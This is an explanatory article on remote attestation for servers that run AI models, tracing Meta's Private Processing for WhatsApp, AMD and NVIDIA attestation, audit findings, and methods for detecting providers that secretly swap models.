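# What a passed attestation proves about an AI system's behavior and what it does not

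## How remote attestation works and what it means to pass

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence about its own state to a remote party, who checks it. The evidence usually identifies the software the machine loaded at startup. A bank can use attestation to refuse transactions with a computer in an unknown state, and the maker of a machine-learning model can use it to release the model only to devices that will keep the model secret. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), describes both uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it to give the field a common vocabulary.

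Companies that run AI models on servers have adopted remote attestation because users who send private messages to a model in a data center cannot inspect the machine running it. With attestation, a user's phone can check which program the server is running before sending the message. If the check succeeds, the attestation has passed. It is easy to then call the AI system trustworthy or safe, but whether a pass justifies that depends on what it consists of.

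Remote attestation is easiest to follow in the servers behind some of WhatsApp's AI features, which millions of people could be using without noticing. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version October 20, 2026) describes these servers in enough detail to trace an attestation from power-on to the first message. This section introduces a few tools before tracing it.

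### Hashes, signatures, nonces and sealed machines

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns data of any size into a short digest of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and SHA-384 produces 384. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, or to recover the data from a digest. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same 100-gigabyte file by comparing a few dozen characters. When a machine records the digest of code or settings as it loads them, engineers call the digest a measurement.

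A digest only identifies a program, and you can't tell from it what the program is for. Two builds of the same program that differ only in an embedded timestamp have unrelated digests.

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed message stating that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. Certificates can form a chain in which each key signs the certificate for the next, and the checker follows the chain up to a root key that it already holds.

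A nonce is a random number that the checking party chooses and sends with its request. The machine has to include this number in what it signs. Evidence recorded last week contains a different number, so an attacker cannot pass the check by replaying it.

Attestation evidence is trustworthy only if the server's owner cannot read the private key that signs it. An owner who could read the key could sign whatever evidence a customer wanted to see. Attestation therefore requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system, and that can produce attestations. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

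On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can read all their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's design protects virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor. The chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts to swap or replay memory pages. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys, measures the virtual machine as it starts and signs the attestation evidence. The user no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but still has to trust AMD and the Secure Processor's firmware, and to trust whoever physically holds the server not to attack the chip.

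### The parties to an attestation

RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and the relying party acts on the outcome, for instance by opening a connection. Two further roles supply what the verifier needs. An endorser, typically the hardware maker, vouches for the attester's ability to produce evidence securely, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect. One entity can play several roles. In Private Processing, attestation happens at two levels, and the roles fall like this:

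| Role | A phone checks Meta's server | Meta's server checks its GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | the confidential virtual machine | the GPU |
| Verifier and relying party | the WhatsApp app | the confidential virtual machine |
| Endorser | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Meta, through a log that Cloudflare keeps | NVIDIA |

In the middle column, Meta runs the server, writes the app that checks it, and supplies the values the app expects. The design depends heavily on AMD's signature and Cloudflare's log because they are the parts of the check that Meta does not control.

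RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes an attested system as one that a verifier has found to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The RFC leaves the definition of a good state to the verifier's owner, who writes it as an appraisal policy. If that policy accepts a build with a serious bug, machines running the build will pass. The RFC also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about the system. Attestation supplies evidence about trustworthiness to whoever has to make that choice.

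### Turning many components into one measurement

A server starts in stages. Firmware starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. Software that measured itself could report anything, so each stage measures the next one before launching it. The bootloader therefore records a tampered kernel's digest before that kernel gets control.

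The record has to be one that later stages cannot rewrite. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the classic solution, a security chip whose registers no program can set directly. A program can only extend a register. The chip takes the old value, joins it to the digest of the new component, hashes the two together and puts the result back:

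`new = H(old || H(component))`

Here H is the hash function and || means "joined end to end".

A toy hash shows the effect. It starts from 1 and, for each number in the input, multiplies the running total by 37, adds the number, and keeps the last three digits. If each component is two bytes long, the firmware (12, 5) gives 1 × 37 + 12 = 49, and then 49 × 37 + 5 = 1818, so its digest is 818. The table shows the register's values during a normal start and during a start in which one byte of the kernel has changed from 9 to 8.

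| Component | Digest | Register | Digest, altered kernel | Register, altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reset) | | 000 | | 000 |
| firmware (12, 5) | 818 | 187 | 818 | 187 |
| kernel (40, 9) | 858 | 146 | 857 | 145 |
| application (3, 77) | 557 | 328 | 557 | 291 |

The application is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because the altered kernel's digest affects every later register value. Loading order also affects the final value, which is 492 if the application loads before the kernel. With only three digits, an attacker could search for a fake application whose digest is 594, which would bring the register back to 328. Nobody knows how to carry out that search with SHA-256 or SHA-384.

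From a final value of 291, a verifier can tell that something changed, but not what. The machine therefore also keeps an event log of the individual digests. The log needs no signature, because the verifier recomputes the chain from it and compares the result with the signed register. Any edit to the log produces a mismatch. Fedorkow and colleagues note that operating systems often load things in a varying order, so there may be no single correct final value. The verifier then has to judge the log entry by entry.

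The code that takes the first measurement in any chain has not itself been measured, so the verifier must assume it is correct. If somebody subverts that code, the later measurements are worthless.

In AMD's confidential virtual machines, the Secure Processor builds the launch digest one page of memory at a time, according to Asad and colleagues. Each step hashes together the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions, so the same code at a different address produces a different digest. To know what digest to expect, someone has to rebuild every component and get exactly the same bytes, because even one different timestamp changes the digest.

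### A pass is a conjunction

Let E be the evidence and n the nonce that the verifier sent. Stripped of detail, a pass is four conditions joined by "and":

`pass(E) = the signature chain of E is valid`
`AND measurement(E) is in the accepted set`
`AND nonce(E) = n`
`AND firmware version(E) ≥ the minimum`

On AMD hardware, the signature chain has three keys. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs the certificate of a key unique to the chip, and the chip's key signs the report. A careful verifier keeps its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. It also checks whether AMD has revoked any certificate in the chain.

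Asad and colleagues point out that a valid signature establishes only where the report came from. A genuine chip will sign a report about a backdoored image just as it will sign one about a clean image. To determine whether the image is acceptable, the verifier compares the report's measurements with an accepted set, which can be a single value, a list, or a rule for deciding which values count.

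The nonce goes in a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data before the Secure Processor signs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that pass requests along to language models, describes the usual method of using this field to commit to both the nonce and the current connection's public key, which ties the evidence to that connection.

The condition on firmware exists because old firmware has known vulnerabilities. AMD enforces it by having the chip derive its signing key from both a secret fused into the silicon and the version numbers of its firmware. A machine rolled back to an old version therefore signs with a different key, and by design it cannot compute the key of a newer version.

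Real policies contain more conditions, such as a requirement that debugging be switched off, but they have the same logical form. A pass requires every condition to hold, so the verifier can infer each condition and whatever follows from them. None of the conditions concerns a model's answers, refusals or other outputs. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the relying party has evidence after the checks that the remote system launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes this result as "code identity, not benignity", and Asad and colleagues treat a measurement as an identity, not an assertion about behavior.

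### How a Private Processing server starts

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them. Features such as summaries of unread messages need a language model too large for a phone, so the text has to go to a server. Meta says it aims to do this without making the text available to itself, WhatsApp or anyone else.

Two kinds of confidential virtual machine do the work. An orchestrator receives the phone's request and coordinates the response, and predictors run the language models. Both run on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA H100 GPUs do the heavy computation. The white paper describes a start-up in five layers:

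1. The AMD Secure Processor computes the launch digest, which covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line (its start-up settings) and the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses while starting.
2. The boot process checks the initial RAM disk against the hash that the launch digest includes.
3. The initial RAM disk hashes the root file system, the machine's main body of software, and compares the result with a SHA-256 value stored inside the initial RAM disk itself.
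4. If the machine has a GPU, the virtual machine requests the GPU's own attestation report and compares it with NVIDIA's expected values. On a mismatch the virtual machine shuts down.
5. Two programs from the root file system, the package loader and the attestation agent, check the containers, which are sealed packages holding the actual services, and collect proof that each one appears in a public log.

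In the third step, one layer stores the expected hash of the next. This has much the same effect as the extend rule, which accumulates digests in a register. If someone changes a byte of the root file system, the boot fails unless they also change the stored hash, and that changes the launch digest, which covers the file containing the hash.

Containers, models and prompts need separate treatment because Meta builds and updates them independently of the base system. For these, Meta uses a transparency log, a public record of hashes of released software that makes secret releases detectable. Before a release, Meta sends the hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which records it with a timestamp and a sequence number and returns a signature, called the transparency proof. Meta notes that this simple log lacks the tree structure that would let outsiders check that nobody has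 rewritten old entries. They therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to change or delete them.

Proofs also expire, after weeks for the base system and months for models. To withdraw something sooner, Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours. Eligible researchers can obtain and inspect the logged programs, but not the models or the system prompts.

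### What the phone checks before it sends a message

The phone first connects to Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the phone's network address while Meta's systems pick a server, which makes it hard to direct a particular person to a tampered server. The phone then opens an encrypted connection and includes a fresh nonce in its opening message.

The attestation agent on the server creates a new key pair for the connection and gathers the nonce, AMD's certificates and the transparency proofs into a bundle. It then asks the AMD Secure Processor for a report whose free field holds a hash of the new public key and a hash of the bundle. The agent packs everything into a certificate and returns it. One AMD signature covers the launch digest directly and, through the hashes, the connection key, the nonce and the proofs for everything loaded later.

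The app works through a list of its own:

- The certificate is well formed, and its signature matches its public key.
- The AMD report contains the hashes of that public key and of the bundle.
- The nonce is the one that the phone sent.
- Every transparency proof that the policy requires is present, valid, in date and absent from the revocation list.
- The report's signature leads back to AMD's root key.
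- The firmware version and the security settings satisfy the policy.

The app comes with AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions, the permitted settings and the log's public key built in, so the server cannot substitute its own. The phone sends the message only if every check succeeds.

The phone accepts any digest that carries a current signature from the log under the right namespace, rather than checking it against a list of approved hashes stored in the app. A namespace is a label, such as "orchestrator container", that keeps one kind of artifact from being accepted in place of another. The set of accepted digests grows each time Meta logs a release. An accepted digest is one that Meta submitted and Cloudflare recorded, but nobody outside Meta has necessarily examined the code.

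The phone's list also stops at the orchestrator. The orchestrator runs the same kind of attestation when it passes work to a predictor. The phone sends its timestamp and firmware requirements, and the orchestrator applies either those or its own, whichever are stricter. The phone's assurance about the machine that runs the language model therefore depends on the orchestrator's measured code carrying out this second check properly.

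### What GPU attestation measures, and how the weights get in

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that define it. The GPU's attestation does not cover them, even though they are in the GPU's memory while the model runs.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, the GPU's report holds 64 records and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. Each record contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, much as AMD's chips do, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier then fetches NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements for those versions and compares them with the report, record by record. NVIDIA's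 *GPU Claims*, a reference page for developers, lists similar outcomes: the driver version, the VBIOS version, and whether the measurements match.

NVIDIA generates the expected values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, and its *Architecture Overview* describes a central service that distributes them. The values therefore cannot refer to a model that a customer loads months later. The GPU receives weights as data after start-up, just as it receives a user's prompt.

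The GPU's report is still useful. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks an Intel TDX report and the GPU's report together, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link only after the whole chain validates. The party learns that the weights, whatever they are, sit in a genuine GPU with known firmware and protected memory.

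Software has to supply the hash of the weights, and the simplest way is for the server program to compute it. In one of the designs in *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server runs inside a confidential virtual machine, hashes the proprietary weight file it loads, and binds the hash into the evidence. The verifier can believe the hash because it has measured the server and can read the server's source code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a design much like this, in which the program hashes the weights once at start-up and uses that hash for every later answer. In both designs, AMD's or Intel's signature covers the program, but the hash is reliable only if the program is correct, because the hardware would also sign evidence from a faulty program that attached the right hash to the wrong weights.

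Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, instead commits to the weights before they load. Its tool splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes together in a tree until a single 32-byte root remains. Tinfoil places that root on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. When the server reads the weights from disk, a standard component of the Linux kernel checks every block against the root and returns an error if any bit differs. These checks make loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, and the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. For an open model, anyone can download the published weights, compute the root and compare it with Tinfoil's.

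In Private Processing, Meta logs the model along with the other artifacts, recording its digest under a separate namespace. The predictor loads the model file only after checking it against the transparency proof. The file format can hold weights but not executable code, which blocks one way of getting an unlogged program onto the machine. Meta keeps the models private, so an outsider can verify that the predictor is using a file Meta logged but cannot obtain that file to test it.

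## The premises between "attestation passed" and "the system is safe"

Outsiders cannot test the models that Meta logs, but they still learn from a pass that a genuine chip started an isolated environment and loaded software whose hashes are in the accepted set. If that software correctly checks the weights before loading them, as Meta's predictor is meant to, the hashes of the loaded weights are also in the accepted set.

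A passed attestation shows which software a machine loaded only if the cryptography is sound, the chip maker's keys and firmware are secure, the code that takes the first measurement is correct, and nobody has physically attacked the chip. This is a large improvement over an ordinary server, where users have to take the operator's word for what it runs. But whether the system is safe depends on what happens when people use it, which the attestation doesn't show.

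### Identity, property, behavior and safety

An AI system's identity, properties, behavior and safety are different things. Its identity is which artifact it is, for example which weights file. A property is something true of the artifact, for instance that the file contains no executable code. Behavior is what the system does with given inputs, and safety is whether that behavior is acceptable in the setting where people use it.

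A hash can identify a model that summarizes unread messages, but to learn how the model behaves, someone has to give it conversations and read the summaries. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the findings are frequencies. For example, the model might leave out a change of plan in 2% of conversations. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on who relies on the summaries. Friends who don't learn that dinner was canceled will be annoyed, but a nurse reading summaries of patients' messages could miss a worsening symptom, even with the same weights, hash and 2% rate.

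Identity constrains behavior, because the same weights, surrounding software, input and random numbers will produce nearly the same output. A hash is therefore enough to know how a model behaves, but only if someone has already studied the model with that hash and published the findings.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) made this point about ordinary software in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. The relying party wants to know whether a remote program obeys some security policy, but learns only which executable is running. It has to take the vendor's word for how that executable behaves, because the signatures don't verify behavior.

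### The five premises

To get from a pass to "the system behaves safely", a person has to add five premises:

1. The evidence is fresh and comes from the machine that will handle the request.
2. The measurements cover everything that shapes the system's behavior.
3. The machine is still running what it measured.
4. Somebody knows how the measured system behaves.
5. That behavior is acceptable where people will use the system.

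If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model together with its server software and system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's text), and has published their hashes with the results. Fresh evidence from the right machine shows that the machine loaded artifacts with those hashes. If nothing else shapes the behavior, the whole setup matches what the evaluator tested. If nothing has changed since loading, it still matches when the user's message arrives. The evaluator's results then apply to this server, and the user can decide whether they are good enough.

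Any of the premises can fail while the others hold and the attestation still passes. An attacker might obtain evidence from a clean machine and answer the user from a different one. The operator might edit a system prompt that no measurement covers, or somebody might exploit a bug in the server after it starts. The evaluator might have tested the model only in English when the users write in Tamil, so nobody knows how it behaves for them. Or the evaluator might accurately report that the model gets drug doses wrong in 3% of answers, and a hospital might deploy it anyway.

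If one of the premises is false, the system may still be safe, but this argument no longer gives a reason to think so. Small doubts about the premises also add up. If each of the five had a hypothetical 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the 5% chances of failure add up to 25% if no two premises are ever false together.

### Harmful models that pass and harmless ones that fail

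Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on data full of wrong drug doses, perhaps without knowing it. The developer hashes the weights, logs the hash and loads the file on a server in a TEE. Every check passes, and will keep passing as long as nobody changes the model. A passed attestation is therefore not sufficient for safety, even when everyone involved is honest.

Passing attestation is not necessary for safety either. A rebuild that differs only in its timestamp has a new hash, so the verifier rejects a program that does exactly what the old one did. In Private Processing, transparency proofs expire, so a server that passed on Monday can fail on Tuesday even if its software hasn't changed.

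Haldar and colleagues saw that this would become a practical problem wherever people patch software often. Users may apply any subset of the available patches in any order. Even ignoring order, ten optional patches allow 1,024 subsets, each with its own hash. Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes will always be behind, and users may put off a security fix because installing it would make them fail the check. A failed attestation is a good reason not to send private data, because the user no longer knows what software is on the other end, but it is weak evidence that the software is dangerous.

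### Early attempts to attest properties

Both cases arise because the verifier checks a hash rather than the property or behavior that matters. In 2004 two groups proposed attesting the property directly.

Haldar and colleagues wanted a trusted program on the remote machine to examine the software there and report what it found. They used a language-based virtual machine such as Java's, which is a program that runs portable code, not a simulated computer as in SEV-SNP. The verifier still checks the hashes of everything up to and including this virtual machine. The virtual machine then checks or enforces properties of the application it runs and signs the result. Different implementations can pass if they have the required property.

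One of their two prototypes was a file-sharing network similar to Gnutella, in which dishonest participants could flood a victim with traffic by sending false replies. The server sent each participant's virtual machine a small program that checked outgoing messages. It verified that a reply announcing a computer's address gave that computer's own address, and that any file offered in a search result existed on the disk. The checks added almost no time, as five thousand exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without them.

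The other prototype was for a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server sent each computer a test suite that timed a typical calculation and measured the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic, then assigned work based on the results. Attested evaluations of AI models, which run a test inside a TEE and sign the outcome, work in much the same way.

Neither prototype used trusted hardware, so their chains of certificates began with the operating system. More fundamentally, somebody has to write the property down as a check that a program can run. This is easy for "this file exists on the disk" but much harder for "this medical advice is sound." If a second model graded the advice, users would need evidence that the grader was reliable.

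In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble warned in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that content providers could shut out Linux or OpenOffice, however secure those are, by accepting only a few well-known configurations. Reporting an exact configuration also shows attackers which weaknesses to try. Sadeghi and Stüble defined a property as an aspect of a platform's behavior with respect to some requirement, such as keeping processes strictly separate. Two platforms with entirely different software can share a property, and the verifier should need to know only whether a platform has it.

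Ideally a trusted component would work out a platform's properties from its configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice, and brought in a third party to do it. An evaluator whom both sides trust studies a configuration and signs a certificate stating that it has property P. With E again as the evidence, the condition on the measurement in an ordinary pass becomes:

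`a trusted evaluator has certified that measurement(E) has property P`

In one version, the security chip checks the certificate against its own measurements and then signs only the property and the nonce, so the verifier never sees the configuration. This solves the problem of the harmless rebuild, because the evaluator can certify both builds. It helps less with the harmful model, because someone still has to determine whether the configuration has the property, and if they are wrong, the chip will sign the wrong answer. A newly discovered bug can also make a certificate wrong. The simplest remedy is short certificate lifetimes, which Sadeghi and Stüble themselves called unsatisfying.

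### Coker's five principles

Four years later, researchers at MITRE and the US National Security Agency asked what any attestation system should provide. Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2008), in *Attestation*, defined attestation as making a claim about a target's properties and supplying evidence that supports the claim. The party that judges the evidence usually has to predict behavior. Coker and colleagues set a demanding standard for that prediction: the judge needs to know that the target will not enter an unacceptable state for as long as the judge goes on trusting it. They proposed five principles:

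- Fresh information: the evidence should reflect the running system as well as the files on its disk.
- Comprehensive information: measurement tools should be able to reach the target's full internal state.
- Constrained disclosure: the target should control which measurements each party receives.
- Semantic explicitness: the meaning of each attestation should be explicit.
- Trustworthy mechanism: the attestation system should provide evidence that it is itself trustworthy.

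Two of these conflict, since a target that reveals everything has no control over disclosure. Coker and colleagues suggested a go-between that both sides partly trust. It sees the detailed measurements and passes on only a conclusion, much as the evaluator does in Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme. They also noted that a judge may be able to trust a machine for 15 minutes after an attestation but not for a day.

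Semantic explicitness matters most for AI systems. Attestations should be explicit enough that a judge can combine several of them by valid logical steps and reach a conclusion about the target. "This server is attested" is too vague for this because it omits what was checked. "This server loaded the weights with hash H" can be combined with "the model with hash H refused 97% of the dangerous requests in test T" to reach a conclusion about the server, provided the other premises hold. Writing the claims out this way also makes it obvious when the second one is missing.

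*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a current draft standard, gives verifiers a fixed vocabulary of eight claims about a machine. They cover its individual identity, its configuration, its executable files, its file system, its hardware, whether outsiders can read its memory, how it protects stored secrets, and where its input data comes from. For each claim, the verifier can affirm, warn, advise against trusting the machine, or make no assertion. The draft defines every grade in words. The best grade for executables means the machine loaded only recognized, approved files during and after startup. A lower grade covers recognized files with known bugs.

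None of the eight claims is about what a model outputs. Later documents could add such a claim, but a verifier would need some basis for making it, and the draft does not require verifiers to prove how they arrived at any claim.

### Ruling out a swapped model

A pass is still valuable despite these limits, because providers have an obvious reason to cheat on models. A customer pays for a large model by name and gets back only text, so a provider can save money by answering from a smaller one. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which presents a method for checking hosted models, starts from the same problem and describes model names in these services as claims and not attestations.

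There is good evidence that some sellers cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. It tested three services on eight models each, comparing the style of the answers with a database of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched the wrong model, and another three were suspiciously far from the right one. Two of the services sold access to GPT-5 but gave answers that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Such matches are probabilistic and do not prove which model was running, but the drop in quality was clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

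In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the methods a customer could use, without attestation, to detect that a provider isn't serving the advertised model. Formally, the auditor wants to know whether the provider's outputs have the same probabilities as the advertised model's outputs for every prompt. They focused on a subtle form of cheating in which the provider serves a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights with less precision and is cheaper to run.

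| Method | What the auditor does | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a classifier to tell the original's answers from the quantized copy's | Accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Identity questions | Asks the model what it is | Models name their family and developer, but give details such as size correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction can change the answer |
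| Model equality testing | Compares the statistics of the provider's answers with those of reference answers | No better than chance when the provider substitutes 20% of answers |
| Benchmarks | Compares test scores with the original's | Scores on a general knowledge test differ by less than half a point |
| Log probabilities | Compares the probability reported for each word with a local run | The strongest signal, but the values vary with hardware and software, and many providers withhold them |

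Model equality testing is the most principled of the methods that need only text. It uses a similarity score k, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). With x and x′ standing for two answers from the provider, and y and y′ for two from the reference model, the test computes:

`MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)`

If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is near zero. To decide whether a result is too large to be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. Cai and colleagues ran this test on 70-billion-parameter Llama models with 25 prompts. When the provider used the quantized copy for a fifth of its answers, the test flagged it about 5% of the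 time, which is the same as the false positive rate for an honest provider. On smaller models, the test performed poorly even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

A provider can also defeat some of these methods on purpose. It can recognize well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model, or withhold its sampling settings and blame any difference on them.

Text-only tests have improved since. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests, costing at most five cents, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail. Those results are for cases where the provider replaces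 the model completely. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt, since both change the pattern.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for the settings that honest providers commonly change, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped 10% of answers. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, caught none in the settings where the researchers compared them. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% swap and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights. *From Models to Services* (2026),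 a survey of security for hosted models, says that when the model is closed, statistical audits can only compare a service with its own past answers.

Attestation avoids the sampling problem because the client checks every connection. A provider serving even one request in a thousand from an unapproved model has to fail the check on that request or break one of the trust assumptions. Cai and colleagues recommended TEEs largely for this reason, and measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 64 requests running at once, total output fell about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it fell 15%. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer also exist, but *From Models to Services* reports that one leading method takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

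Cai and colleagues point out that a closed model's name is only an alias for a hash. An outsider can check that the name still refers to the same hash, and so that nobody has swapped the model since an earlier check, but they learn nothing about the model itself from this. Private Processing offers an even weaker guarantee, because Meta could replace one logged model with a worse one and every check would still pass. The log would show the replacement, but only someone reading it would notice.

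### What the swap is worth in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much safety a user gains by ruling out a swap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a provider has secretly replaced the model an evaluator tested. The tested model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests and the substitute to 5%. Without attestation, the user should expect this rate of harmful answers:

`0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%`

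If a pass rules out the substitute, the expected rate falls to that of the tested model:

`0 × 5% + 1 × 1% = 1.0%`

Passing attestation a hundred more times leaves the figure at 1.0%. Lowering it requires improving the model, improving its guardrails, or using the model for something less risky.

The gain is the chance of a swap multiplied by the difference between the two harm rates, here 0.10 × 4 percentage points = 0.4 points. It is negative when the substitute is less harmful than the genuine model. If the substitute gave harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, the expected rate would rise from 0.95% to 1.0% after a pass. Zhang and colleagues found something like this when they tried to trick models into answering dangerous requests. With one technique, the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a customer who insisted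 on the genuine model would have received the one with the higher score. The resellers' versions may have scored lower because they were worse at giving useful answers, including harmful ones.

The 1% in the example comes entirely from the evaluator. If the operator's system prompt raises the real rate to 3% and no measurement covers the prompt, a user who sees a pass will believe the rate is 1% when it is 3%. The example also assumes that a pass reduces the chance of a swap to zero. If an attacker can sometimes present another machine's evidence, leaving a 2% chance of a swap, the expected rate is 1.08%.

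## Evidence from the wrong time or the wrong machine

An attacker can present another machine's evidence without forging anything, because evidence is data that anyone can copy and forward. In a replay attack, the attacker reuses evidence that a good machine produced earlier. In a relay attack, the attacker passes the user's request to a good machine, returns that machine's fresh evidence to the user, and keeps the user's connection. In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the connection to a machine other than the one the user meant to reach, and that machine presents valid evidence.

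If any of these works, the user may send private messages to the attacker. An evaluator's test results for the approved model also become irrelevant, because a different program may be writing the answers.

### Two audits and three kinds of staleness

Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports the review by one of them, Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with the source code and access to running servers. They assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access to the machines, but did not attempt physical attacks.

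They found 28 issues, of which 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. By the final report in August 2025, Meta had fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four, including two of the high-severity ones. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational. Some of the most serious issues involved inputs that the measurements did not cover, which is a problem for the second premise. Two others concerned the age of the evidence and of the firmware.

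In the first finding, TOB-WAPI-7, the server's attestation report contained no timestamp and no random number from the phone. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains the danger. Private Processing connections use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, which normally limits the damage from a stolen session key to one session. Without a freshness check, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could copy its report and private key, then run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Every phone that connected would have accepted it. Meta fixed this by adding to the report the random number that the phone sends at the start of each TLS connection.

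The second, TOB-WAPI-8, concerned AMD's firmware. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from machines running old versions, so the phone required a minimum version. But it read the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, so an attacker who controlled old firmware could make the firmware give a newer number. The phone now reads the version from AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. Old firmware cannot fake this, because each firmware version signs with its own key.

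The other company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One was the same firmware flaw. Another was that nothing checked the age of the transparency proofs, the signatures showing that Cloudflare had logged a piece of software. An attacker could have kept using an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. A nonce does not prevent this, because the evidence would be fresh and would accurately describe a machine running an old version of software that Meta had long since patched.

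Meta also addressed the lack of expiry dates, and proofs now expire. NCC Group counted this problem among its three most notable findings, but Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary of the first audit, rates it as only informational.

### Fresh evidence, wrong connection

A nonce alone does not stop a relay attack either, because the attacker can forward it to the good machine. That machine signs a fresh report containing the nonce, and the report meets all four conditions for a pass because they cover only the evidence, not the connection.

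*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this problem for SGX, an earlier Intel TEE. The usual remedy, putting the connection's public key in the report's free field, adds a fifth condition:

`AND key(E) = the server's public key in this connection`

The attacker can still forward the report but cannot complete the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Completing it requires the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the good machine.

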